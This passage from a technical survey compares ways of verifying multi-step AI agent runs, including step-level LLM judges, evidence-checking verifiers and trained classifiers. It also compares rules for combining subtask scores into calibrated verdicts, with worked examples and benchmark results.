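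A judge with a similar rubric would presumably give an answer of 12 the lowest grade on step 2 of the egg plan. Five grades are hardly necessary for a subtraction, but they are more useful for a plan that includes every critical step but has a minor omission, which the planning rubric grades as 4.

A step fails if its score is below 3, or below 2.5 for parameter generation. Guo and colleagues chose these thresholds using 52 separate traces. When they shifted all the thresholds by half a point so that the judge flagged more steps, recall rose from 0.89 to 0.92, but the false positive rate doubled from 7% to 14%.

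Without the graded examples, the judge's overall agreement with people fell from 0.84 to 0.76. About 43% of the cases where the judge disagreed with most of the human raters involved partly correct output, which the judge tended to grade more harshly than people did.

Replacing the judge with hand-written rules while keeping the graph lowered recall from 0.89 to 0.62. In a separate comparison without the graph, a set of 47 rules had a false positive rate of 5%, against 7% for AgentEval. So the rules raised few false alarms but missed many failures. This is compatible with Wei and colleagues' result, because their checks were written for individual tasks with a known target state. A few dozen rules for three whole workflows must also check open-ended plans and answers, which are much harder to test in code.

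*MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks delegated to agents, uses both methods. Code checks facts such as whether the agent sent exactly one reply in an email thread, and LLM judges check requirements that allow different wording. An attempt must pass every check that applies. Reviewers agreed with the judges on 97.5% of sampled verdicts about database changes, 92% about final messages and 100% about following instructions. The reviewers saw each verdict and its explanation before deciding, which may have raised agreement.

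A rubric can also be wrong before anyone uses it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) describes a verifier for web agents in which a language model writes a new rubric for each task. For a request to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify, an early rubric also required ticket information and links, which the user had not asked for. When the model wrote the rubric and graded the run in the same call, its criteria tended to fit what the agent had done. The model now writes the rubric from the task alone, before it reads the run.

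### What scoring against received inputs hides and reveals

AgentEval's judge scores later steps against the context they received, so it should give step 2 of the run with the slip a low score and steps 3 and 4 high ones. An engineer then knows which step to repair. But the high score on step 4 doesn't show that its answer, 16 dollars, is wrong.

Rosset and colleagues also grade each criterion by whether the agent acted reasonably given what it knew at that point. In one task, an agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier penalised that choice but not the later step of looking up Timberlake's net worth.

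The user would still have the wrong person's net worth, so the verifier also gives a separate outcome label for whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Process and outcome can differ even when the agent makes no mistake. For example, an agent that finds the right product but is blocked by a login wall before adding it to the cart gets full credit for process but fails on outcome.

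People, too, seem to find the process harder to judge than the outcome. Pairs of annotators labelled 106 runs without seeing the verifier's output. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.57 on whether the task succeeded and 0.45 on whether the agent had worked correctly. So when a judge disagrees with one person's step labels, that is weaker evidence that the judge is wrong than when it disagrees about the outcome.

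AgentEval's score for a step also depends on earlier steps more than its prompts suggest. In one customer-service run, step 2 chose the wrong tool, and the next three steps scored 2.1, 1.8 and 2.3. When Guo and colleagues replaced step 2's output with a correct one and evaluated the later steps again, those scores rose to 4.6, 4.3 and 4.1.

Under a strictly local standard, those three steps should have passed the first time if they had handled their bad input sensibly. They may have failed because the wrong tool returned something they couldn't use, which would have the same effect as a missing input. Guo and colleagues caution that the rise reflects both the effect of the correction and the judge's reaction to better context. Either way, a low score from AgentEval doesn't prove that the step itself was at fault.

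### Judges that gather evidence before deciding

*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) warns that an LLM judge may reward a plausible log even when the file the agent was supposed to produce doesn't exist. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues present Sauron, a verifier that must find and check evidence before giving a verdict.

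Sauron scores criteria in a rubric. Some describe single subtasks, but no arrows connect them, so Sauron scores nodes without tracing errors between them. In one example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. One criterion is that the total for Amazon purchases in the report matches the account data. Sauron works as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short guide to the run.
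2. For each group, an investigator model searches the trace and the final state in small portions. In the example, it finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
3. The investigator submits each finding as a = (x, t, ℓ), where x is the claim, t is the type of evidence and ℓ is its exact location.
4. A verifier retrieves the source at ℓ. Code checks exact claims, such as a stored value. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call sees only the claim and the source.
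5. The investigator proposes "met" or "unmet", and Sauron accepts the proposal only if verified claims support it. Here the totals differ, so the criterion is unmet.

If the budget runs out first, Sauron marks the criterion unmet and notes that evidence was missing. Without that note, a reader could mistake an unfinished investigation for a failed subtask. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) has an even stricter rule for passing. Language models may propose checks and audit the results, but they cannot award a pass, and the system reports failed or unavailable checks as "not verified".

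Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by an assistant built on Claude Opus 4.8. The median run had 20 tool calls. People had labelled 2,586 criteria, 411 about process, such as whether the agent consulted an account before reporting its balance, and 2,175 about outcome. They labelled about 30% of all the criteria as unmet.

The evaluation compared Sauron with four other verifiers. Gandalf inspects the final state with tools, and Archipelago compares snapshots from before and after the run. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed procedure designed for programming tasks, while Autorubric reads only the agent's final reply. All five used GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 scores measure how well each verifier found unmet criteria.

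| Verifier | Sees final state | Sees trace | F1, process | F1, outcome | Cost of all 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | yes | no | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | yes | no | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | yes | yes | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |
| Autorubric | no | no | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |

Sauron's lead over Gandalf is wider on process criteria, as one would expect if the trace helps. In a test on 860 criteria, removing the trace lowered Sauron's F1 by 0.15, whereas turning off claim verification lowered it by only 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. Most of the benefit in that test therefore came from having the right evidence. Access to evidence is not sufficient, though, since Agent-as-a-Judge had both sources and still did poorly.

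Sanayei and colleagues also created 637 pairs of runs, each with one run that had a planted fault and one that didn't. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf detected 74% and raised a false alarm on 7%, even with the full trace.

On the 100 ordinary runs, Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 criteria. In 48 of these, Sauron applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did, much as AgentEval's judge was strict about partly correct work. All but three of the differences were over what the criterion meant rather than over the facts, so better evidence can't settle them, though clearer criteria might.

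All 100 runs came from one agent in one domain and belong to an internal collection. Sanayei and colleagues also warn that text written by the agent could still mislead the model-based checks. They have not tested Sauron against agents trained to exploit it.

### A classifier trained on human labels

VeriLA, by Sung and colleagues, starts with a registry of nine roles, such as "add", "subtract" and "sort". People define each role's input, output and format, and write its criteria for success. The "subtract" role, for example, takes a list of operands and returns one number or date. Its criteria are whether the result is correct, whether the format is right and whether the context is enough to solve the subtask. GPT-4o then scores the subtask on each criterion.

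The classifier combines these scores with signals of the agent's confidence, of which there are three main kinds. Verbalised confidence is a number that the model states along with its answer. Logit-based confidence comes from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. Self-consistency measures whether the model gives the same answer again. VeriLA runs the prompt five more times with more randomness and calculates

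c = (1/M) Σ 1[agreement(Ŷᵢ, Ỹ) > θ]

where Ỹ is the original answer, Ŷᵢ is the answer from rerun i, M is 5 and θ is 0.5. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree closely enough and 0 otherwise. Suppose that step 2 first returned 12 and the reruns gave 13 four times and 12 once. Then c is 0.2, which is a warning even to someone who doesn't know the right answer. If the model made the same slip every time, c would be 1.

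VeriLA also records each subtask's type and position in the plan graph, measured by the number of subtasks it depends on directly and its shortest distance from the start. Both numbers are 1 for step 2. Step 3 depends on two subtasks, but its distance is also 1 because an arrow leads to it directly from step 1.

All 26 features go into a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees (100 here). Sung and colleagues tried eight types of classifier, and the random forest had the highest average accuracy. They trained a separate forest for each of four datasets.

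| Dataset | Average subtasks per task | Subtasks for training | Subtasks for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 4 | 778 | 195 |
| Date Understanding | 3.5 | 327 | 82 |
| Object Counting | 2.5 | 211 | 53 |
| Multi-step Arithmetic | 5.6 | 578 | 145 |

Average accuracy was 0.88. It was similar for most types of subtask but lower for identifying operands in GSM8K, where the agents often got the format wrong.

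Sung and colleagues removed one group of features at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy fell in every case, most when they removed the scores for the human-written criteria and only slightly when they removed the self-consistency features. GPT-4o produces those criterion scores, so the classifier's most valuable input is an LLM judge's assessment. The forest learns from human labels how much weight to give that assessment alongside the other signals.

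The 0.88 accuracy was measured under favourable conditions. GPT-4o did all the planning and carried out the subtasks, the problems were short with answers that are easy to check, and the researchers removed invalid plans by hand. For GSM8K, they kept only the 973 of 1,975 subtasks on which all three annotators agreed, which probably excluded many of the hardest cases. Accuracy also depends on how often subtasks fail. If 88% of subtasks were correct, a classifier that passed all of them would also score 0.88.

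Labels are the main expense of this approach, and some later projects get them from language models. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trains a step verifier for data-analysis agents on steps labelled by two models. The labels were 86.0% accurate in 100 manual spot checks. In *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for step verifiers, three models vote on whether one action is better than another, and people agreed with the result in 96 of 100 sampled cases. Such labels are cheaper, but a classifier trained on them can learn the labelling model's mistakes.

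For each subtask, VeriLA's classifier predicts success or failure and gives a confidence score. Sung and colleagues combine these confidence scores into a single score for the whole task.

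## How are subtask scores combined into one verdict?

Suppose a verifier applies the local standard to the egg run with the single slip and scores its four steps 0.95, 0.40, 0.90 and 0.92. Only step 2, where the slip occurred, scores low. Someone who has to accept or reject the answer of 16 dollars needs one verdict, so the verifier uses an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the four scores into one. Depending on the rule, the combined score for this run ranges from 0.31 to 0.85.

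### Rules that ignore the arrows

The strictest rule requires every step to pass. With scores s₁ to sₙ and a threshold θ, the run passes only if sᵢ ≥ θ for every i. At a threshold of 0.5, the egg run fails on step 2. The rule assumes that every step is necessary and that the verifier rarely fails a sound one. False alarms become a serious problem in longer runs. At the 7% false positive rate of Guo and colleagues' AgentEval, the rule would reject about 35% of flawless six-step runs if false alarms were independent.

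The minimum, min(s₁, …, sₙ), gives the egg run a score of 0.40. This treats a run as only as good as its weakest step, so a run with one doubtful step scores the same as a run with four equally doubtful steps.

The mean, (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, gives 0.79. It weights all steps equally and lets good steps make up for a bad one. This is reasonable for measuring progress, as CRAB's completion ratio does, but Janet's income is wrong however well the other three steps went. King and colleagues likewise object that high confidence in most conditions can compensate for low confidence in a required condition.

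The mean also depends on how someone divided up the task. If the plan had four more trivial steps that each scored 1, the mean would rise from 0.79 to 0.90, though the answer would be just as wrong. If the original four steps were instead grouped, with steps 1, 3 and 4 in one group and step 2 in another, the mean of the two group means would be 0.66.

The product, s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ, gives 0.31. Grouping the steps differently doesn't change it, and neither does adding steps that score 1. It never exceeds the minimum score, and each added step that scores below 1 lowers it. Using the product assumes that the scores are probabilities of a particular kind, which this section defines later.

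A long run gets a low product even if every step scores well, so some researchers use the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of n scores. For the egg run, it is 0.75. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses the geometric mean to choose the best of eight candidate solutions to visual reasoning problems. This rule was the best or nearly the best across model sizes and benchmarks, but simpler rules, such as the share of steps judged correct, generally showed similar gains. The choice of rule may therefore matter less when picking among several attempts at one problem than when deciding whether to trust a single run.

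### Weights taken from the graph

None of these formulas uses the arrows. Sung and colleagues propose weighted means that do, on the idea that some positions in the plan matter more than others. Their first formula uses distance:

Score = Σ(sᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ(1 / dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the length of the shortest path between step i and one end of the graph. Steps near the start count most with source distance, and steps near the final answer count most with sink distance. The assumption is that steps near an end of the plan are more critical.

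As printed, the formula divides by zero at the end node, whose distance from itself is 0. The figures below avoid this by adding 1 to every distance.

The other formula uses degree, the number of arrows at a node:

Score = Σ(degᵢ × sᵢ) / Σ degᵢ

Outdegree counts the arrows leaving a step, so it favours steps whose output many others use. Indegree counts the arrows entering a step, so it favours steps that use the output of many others. Both assume that better-connected steps have more influence on the result.

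| Rule | Weight of step 1 | Weight of step 2 | Weight of step 3 | Weight of step 4 | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Outdegree | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Indegree | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| Source distance | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Sink distance | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

All four weighted rules give the faulty step less than a quarter of the weight, so the slip lowers their scores less than it lowers the plain mean. This depends on which step contains the slip. If steps 1 and 2 swapped scores, the outdegree score would drop to 0.61 while the mean stayed at 0.79.

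The zero weights are more worrying. Outdegree gives the final step no weight because no other step uses its output. Suppose the first three steps scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90, but the last multiplication was clearly wrong and scored 0.05. The outdegree score would be 0.94 for a run that almost certainly gave the wrong answer. Indegree has a similar problem at the start of the graph, where it ignores the step that reads the numbers from the question, which Sung and colleagues describe as a common source of error in GSM8K.

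Degrees also depend on how the graph was drawn. Shi and colleagues' transitive reduction would leave a simple chain in which steps 1, 2 and 3 have equal outdegree, and the same four scores would then combine to 0.75 instead of 0.83.

### VeriLA's test of its rules

Sung and colleagues compared the minimum, the mean and the four weighted rules as ways to decide which tasks a person should review first. For each of their four datasets, they ranked the tasks from lowest to highest combined score, then plotted the share of all failed tasks a reviewer would find by checking a given percentage of the list. A task counted as failed if its last step's output didn't match the reference answer.

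No rule was best on all four datasets. Sink distance was the quickest to find every failure in Object Counting but the slowest in Date Understanding. Source distance generally did better than sink distance, except on GSM8K. Sung and colleagues take the GSM8K result to mean that closeness to the start is the stronger signal there, since the first step often goes wrong, but source distance doing worse suggests the opposite. The mean and outdegree were the most stable, and Sung and colleagues suggest them as defaults for new datasets.

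Outdegree did well, which is a little surprising because it ignores the step whose output decides whether the task succeeded. It may have done well because an early mistake usually ruins the final answer too, so a low score near the start is a good sign that the task will fail. The plans were also short. In a two-step plan, outdegree is the first step's score and indegree is the second's, so the results may depend more on where agents make mistakes on these problems than on the rules themselves.

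The test didn't include the product of the subtask scores, and it measured only the order of the tasks. Order is enough for a reviewer who works from the top of a list, but someone deciding whether to accept a single answer needs to know whether it scored 0.31 or 0.79.

### When is the product exact?

Let Cᵢ mean that step i is right for the task. Probability theory gives an identity, the chain rule, for the chance that all four steps of the egg plan are right:

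P(all right) = P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × P(C₃ | C₁, C₂) × P(C₄ | C₁, C₂, C₃)

The vertical bar means "given that". This is always true, but the last factor asks how likely step 4 is to be right given that all three earlier steps are. Step 4 uses only the outputs of steps 1 and 3. If the graph captures all the dependence between steps, then once steps 1 and 3 are right, knowing that step 2 was right too changes nothing, and the last factor becomes P(C₄ | C₁, C₃). The same simplification works for any DAG if the steps are in topological order:

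P(all right) = the product over all steps i of P(Cᵢ | the parents of i are right)

Multiplying the scores gives the exact probability that every step is right under two conditions. Each score must be the probability that a step is right given that its parents are right, and the graph must include every dependence between steps.

Local scoring nearly meets the first condition. When a step's inputs are right, a locally correct step is also right for the task, so step 3's local score of 0.90 is roughly the number the formula requires. The match is not exact because the judge scored step 3 on subtracting from 12, while the formula requires a score for subtracting from 13. This difference hardly matters for subtraction, but an agent may behave quite differently after a strange search result than after a good one.

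The scores would have to change if the judge used the absolute standard. If the four original scores are exactly the conditional probabilities in the formula, and a wrong input always produces a wrong output, then the steps' unconditional chances of being right are 0.95, 0.38, 0.34 and 0.31. Multiplying these gives 0.04, which is far too low because the product counts step 2's possible error three times, in the scores for steps 2, 3 and 4. The correct value is the minimum, 0.31, because step 4 can be right only if every step before it is right. A designer therefore needs to know which standard the judge applied before choosing between the product and the minimum.

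The second condition is harder to check. In Yao and colleagues' example, the dates in a web form and a database could conflict even though no arrow connected the two. The verifier can also add dependence that the arrows don't show, because if one model judges all the steps and misunderstands the task, it may be wrong about several of them at once.

King and colleagues work out what remains when the dependence is unknown. Their graphs split the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims that must all hold, but the same mathematics applies to steps. If pᵢ is the unconditional probability that step i is right, then

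max{0, Σpᵢ − (n − 1)} ≤ P(all right) ≤ min pᵢ

The upper bound holds because the chance that all the steps are right can't be higher than the chance that any one of them is. The lower bound comes from adding up the chances that each step is wrong, since the chance of at least one error can't be more than that sum. If the egg scores were unconditional, these chances would be 0.05, 0.60, 0.10 and 0.08, which sum to 0.83. The chance of no errors would then be between 0.17 and 0.40.

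The product, 0.31, is inside this range, while the mean and all four weighted means are well above it. An average can never be lower than the smallest score, so it can never be below the range's upper bound. A mean of step scores therefore usually isn't the probability that every step was right.

For long runs, the bounds are too wide to be of much use. If each of 20 steps has a 0.95 chance of being right, the product is 0.36, but the bounds run from 0 to 0.95.

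King and colleagues use the product as an approximation, and in their tests it was better calibrated than the minimum or any mean. They warn that it can count the same doubt several times when claims overlap. In one of their examples, an agent successfully enrolled an employee in health insurance, but the final product was only 0.58. The claims about its main objective each scored between 0.93 and 0.96, which multiplied to 0.71, and further claims about data integrity and company policy lowered the product to 0.58.

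In another example, an agent first tried to create a support case with a status that the system did not allow, then corrected it and completed the task. The graph recorded the rejected attempt but not the correction, so the claim that the agent had followed policy scored 0.10 and the whole run scored 0.08. The rule lets one bad step greatly lower a run's score, even when the verifier has misjudged that step. Using the mean of the claim scores would have reduced the effect of the verifier's mistake.

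### Required nodes and optional ones

Not every subtask is equally necessary, and a rubric can state which ones are. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, uses a rubric tree. The root is the whole task, each leaf is a simple check that scores 0 or 1, and each node in between combines the scores of its children. Children are either critical or non-critical. A parent's score s(v) follows a rule called gate-then-average:

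- s(v) = 0 if any critical child scores below 1.
- If every critical child scores 1, s(v) is the mean of the non-critical children's scores.
- If there are no non-critical children and every critical child scores 1, s(v) = 1.

One task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, where the budget is critical but the individual pieces are not. An agent that gets four of the pieces right scores 0.8 if it stays within the budget and 0 if it doesn't. Within each piece, all the checks are critical, so a wardrobe that misses one requirement scores 0.

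Some nodes are also sequential, which means that if one child fails, the children after it are not scored. If an agent has to find a paper and then its first author's email address, there is no point in checking the address once the agent has found the wrong paper.

The benchmark reports the mean root score and the share of tasks with a perfect score. The best system in 2025, OpenAI Deep Research, had a mean score of 0.54 but completed only 28% of tasks perfectly. So even with vetoes in the tree, a partial score is a poor guide to how often the user gets everything they asked for.

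The result depends heavily on which nodes are judged critical. An evaluator who reviewed 15 of the rubrics agreed with all of them, apart from suggesting two changes to how strict the partial credit was. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents that work across several websites, a language model decides which nodes are critical when it writes the evaluation script. A run could lose all its credit for that part of the task because of one wrong label.

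Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-Eval*, tried to use the same kind of tree for editing PowerPoint slides and found gate-then-average too harsh. In one task, an agent had to add a circle to a diagram, position it correctly and update a second diagram. It added the circle but did neither of the other things, and the gate would have given it 0. They replaced the rule with

s(v) = max{0, c − 0.3 × (1 − m)}

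where c is the mean score of the critical children and m is the mean score of the non-critical ones. The two rules treat critical nodes very differently. Suppose one of two critical children fails and all the non-critical ones pass. Gate-then-average gives 0, and the softer formula gives 0.5. If both critical children pass and every non-critical one fails, gate-then-average again gives 0, because critical nodes only open the gate and earn no credit themselves. The softer formula gives 0.7.

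To test the rubrics, annotators made several attempts at each of 30 tasks, aiming for different levels of completion from no progress to perfect. The rubric scores ranked the attempts in much the same order as the intended levels, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The tau reflects the whole rubric, including the checks at the leaves, so it doesn't show how much the new formula contributed. The formula also no longer has a veto, so an agent can miss something essential and still score well above zero.

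### Credit that depends on earlier steps

A veto can also pass along the edges of a graph, from a failed subtask to the subtasks that depend on it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents DevAI, a set of 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements in total. The requirements of each task form a DAG. In one task, the agent must write a script that hides text in images, then produce images at 1080p, then produce images that contain the word "FUTURE". Each requirement depends on the one before.

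Zhuge and colleagues count the requirements in two ways. The simple count gives credit for each one that the agent meets. The dependency-aware count gives credit only if the agent has also met its prerequisites. If rᵥ is 1 when the agent meets requirement v and 0 when it doesn't, the credit can be written as

creditᵥ = rᵥ × the product of the credits of v's parents

Three human experts agreed on the verdicts for three agents, all running on GPT-4o.

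| Agent | Requirements met, simple count | Requirements met, with dependencies | Whole tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 22.13% | 6.55% | 0% |
| GPT-Pilot | 44.80% | 28.96% | 1.81% |
| OpenHands | 42.89% | 28.68% | 1.81% |

GPT-Pilot and OpenHands lost about a third of their credit, and MetaGPT lost 70%. MetaGPT must often have met a requirement after missing an earlier one that the later one depended on. All three agents score much higher on either count of requirements than on whole tasks, where 1.81% is one task out of 55.

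On the egg run, with a pass mark of 0.5, the simple count is 3 out of 4 and the dependency-aware count is 1 out of 4. These are the local and absolute marks from the first section. In effect, the dependency-aware rule uses the graph to turn local marks into absolute ones.

This works only if an arrow means that the later result is worthless without the earlier one. In the image task, a picture that correctly hides the word "FUTURE" but has the wrong resolution gets no credit for the word. Some users would accept that picture, and for them credit for the word should not depend on the resolution.

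### Weighted rubric trees

Other benchmarks have no veto and express importance through weights. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, ask agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper has a rubric tree, written with one of the paper's authors, and the 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. A leaf scores 1 or 0, and a parent's score is the weighted mean of its children:

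s(v) = Σ(wᵤ × s(u)) / Σwᵤ, summed over the children u of v

People set each weight by hand to reflect a node's importance relative to its siblings, regardless of its difficulty. A leaf's share of the final score is the product of the relative weights on the path up to the root. For example, a leaf with half the weight among its siblings, under a top-level node with a quarter of the weight, is worth one eighth of the total. Few people would set that share directly, so a rubric's author can easily give a leaf more or less influence than intended.

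The leaves check whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results matched the paper. Starace and colleagues note that matching results would be enough to define success, but they include the other leaves so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. A submission can therefore earn a fair amount of credit without reproducing any of the paper's results. In a cheaper version that grades only the code, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4%, and its scores there correlated only weakly (0.48) with those on the full benchmark.

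*SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software design, builds on this method but can also subtract points. Each node has a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A leaf scores 1 if the agent's design satisfies it, −1 if the design contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. In the benchmark's example, three leaves have weights 2, 1 and 3. The design satisfies the first and third, so the score is (2 + 0 + 3)/6 = 0.83. If the design contradicted the second leaf instead of omitting it, the score would be 0.67. A harmful mistake therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, but good work elsewhere can still outweigh it.

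### Scoring the final result as well

All these rules compute the verdict from the subtask scores. A verifier can also check the final result, and either report the outcome of that check separately or include it in the formula.

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores the subtasks and the finished package separately. The benchmark has 11 professional projects, such as an audit or a refinancing, divided into 150 subtasks. The process score is the plain mean of the subtask scores. A second rubric grades the finished package, including whether its files agree with each other, which the mean doesn't measure. All seven systems tested scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the package than on the process.

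*PRISM* (2026), a method for choosing among solutions to reasoning problems, includes the final result and lets it dominate. Its formula is

s = a + b × (step quality)

where a and b depend on whether the verifier considers the final answer correct. A solution with an incorrect answer always scores below 0.3, and one with a correct answer scores at least 0.5. The steps can only change a solution's rank among others with the same verdict. The egg run with two cancelling errors would score at least 0.5 if the verifier accepted its answer of 18, but less than a clean run.

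Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, add everything up instead. They train an agent for data analysis that builds a graph as it works. Some nodes hold data or computed values, others hold claims in words, and the arrows show which value or earlier claim supports each new claim. The score for a run is

R = R_process + R_infer + R_outcome

- R_process is the share of the agent's actions whose code ran without an error.
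- R_infer is the average mark for the claims that the agent derived from earlier claims. A separate model gives +1 if the conclusion follows and −0.5 if it doesn't. The term is 0 if the agent derived no claims.
- R_outcome is a judge's score for the final answer and the part of the graph that supports it, divided by the maximum possible score. It is 0 if the agent never submitted an answer.

The sum has no weights, so each term can add at most 1. A run scores 2 if all its code works and every inference is valid, even if the judge gives the answer 0. A run with a perfect answer scores only 1.5 if half of its actions fail and it has no derived claims. Jin and colleagues use the sum as a training reward, to teach the agent good habits as well as correct answers. The same ranking would be strange in a verdict on whether to trust an answer, and PRISM's formula rules it out.

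For that purpose the extra terms seem to help. The full 8-billion-parameter model scored 73.68 overall on four data-analysis benchmarks. When Jin and colleagues trained it with the outcome term alone, it scored 65.35, which was worse than skipping this stage of training (70.42). The share of claims in its answers that the recorded evidence supported also fell, from 87.61% to 76.46%. They removed both other terms at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered or whether equal weights are a good choice.

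Another version of the model was trained only on single steps, without the earlier training on complete examples of solved tasks. The evidence supported 95.01% of its claims, the highest share of any version, but its overall score was only 37.78.

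## Can the combined score be read as a probability of success?

The egg run with the single slip scored 0.31 under the product rule and 0.79 under the mean. Although both scores lie between 0 and 1, 0.79 is a probability of success only if about 79% of the runs that receive it succeed, and no aggregation rule guarantees that.

### Calibration and ranking

A verifier has to be well calibrated when a user relies on its score to decide whether to accept a run. Suppose accepting a good run gains 1 and accepting a bad one loses 4. If the chance of success is c, accepting gains c − 4(1 − c) on average. This is positive when c is above 0.8, so the user should accept only runs above 0.8. If the verifier gives some runs a score of 0.9 but only half of them succeed, the user expects to gain 0.5 per accepted run but loses 1.5 on average.

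Someone with time to review 20 runs out of 100 instead needs the failed runs to have the lowest scores, no matter how low those scores are. If a verifier halved all its scores, their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but the calibration would change. A constant score can be well calibrated but can't rank runs, as the first section explained. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*. Sorting runs for inspection mainly requires a useful order, whereas deciding automatically whether to accept, retry or escalate requires a threshold that stays reliable.

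The Brier score depends on both properties. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) explains that it splits into a penalty for poor calibration, a reward for separating likely successes from likely failures, and a term that depends only on the overall success rate. A verifier that always gives the true success rate p gets neither the penalty nor the reward, so its Brier score is p(1 − p), a useful baseline for the results below.

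### From one claim to many

Confidence Reasoning Graphs, the method of King and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to turn subtask-like scores into a probability. It needs only the text of one finished run, with no labelled examples, repeated runs or access to the agent's token probabilities. One of their examples is a coding agent that has to fix a function for computing averages, which wrongly skips the last number in a list. The method has four steps:

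1. A language model starts with the claim that the agent succeeded and splits it into smaller claims that are each necessary and together sufficient. Here they might be that the reported bug is gone and that the agent introduced no new defects. The model can also restate a general claim for the task at hand, for example that the repaired loop processes every intended position exactly once. It can refine a claim at most five levels deep.
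2. The model attaches evidence from the trace to each leaf, with step numbers. At step 14, the agent runs the repaired function and gets the expected output, which supports the claim about the loop. In steps 20–25, it gives up on the project's test suite because a required package won't install, so the model labels that evidence "unverified". The third possible label is "undermines".
3. A separate model call scores each leaf. It receives the evidence for that leaf and a shortened trace, in which the cited steps remain in full. The prompt explains that missing evidence means uncertainty and does not make the claim false.
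4. A program multiplies the leaf scores. If the two claims scored 0.90 and 0.70, the run would score 0.63.

The nodes in this graph are claims about the result, and an arrow means that one claim is part of another. The graph therefore can't show that step 3 received a wrong number from step 2. The model is prompted to describe what must be true of the final result and to ignore how the agent tried to achieve it. In the egg example, a run with two errors that cancel out could score well, because it would still end with the right answer of 18 dollars.

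*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) avoids judging single steps because several different actions may be right at any point. Instead, at each step the agent states the probability that the whole run will succeed, given everything so far. The benchmark can then check that probability against the final outcome without anyone labelling the steps.

In the health-insurance example from the previous section, the final score was 0.58, although each claim about the main objective scored at least 0.93. The agent had succeeded, but a user with a threshold of 0.8 would reject this run.

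The run's success doesn't prove that its score of 0.58 was wrong. If the score is well calibrated, 58% of the runs that receive it succeed, and this was one of them. The score was also above the 39% success rate of agents on this benchmark. Only a large group of runs can show whether the scores are too low.

### How the estimates compared with actual success rates

King and colleagues tested the method on 2,094 runs by agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3, all using OpenHands, a general framework for running agents. Of these, 900 were from SWE-bench Verified (software repair), 975 from EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows with many tools) and 219 from SkillsBench (long tasks for which the agent receives written skills). They selected the harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SkillsBench because confidence estimates are less informative when nearly every run succeeds.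 The average success rates on the three benchmarks were 73.3%, 39.2% and 48.9%, respectively.

They compared the graphs with four simpler methods:

- A model reads the run and states a percentage.
- A model does the same, but the prompt suggests breaking success into claims first.
- A model judges the run true or false ten times, and the share of "true" answers is the confidence.
- A second model calculates how probable the text of the agent's last action was, adjusted for length.

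| Method | Model | SWE-bench ECE | SWE-bench AUROC | EnterpriseOps ECE | EnterpriseOps AUROC | SkillsBench ECE | SkillsBench AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| Stated after considering claims | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Ten true-or-false judgements | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
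| Probability of last action | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | Qwen-3.8 27B | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Stated percentage | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Confidence Reasoning Graph | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.65 |

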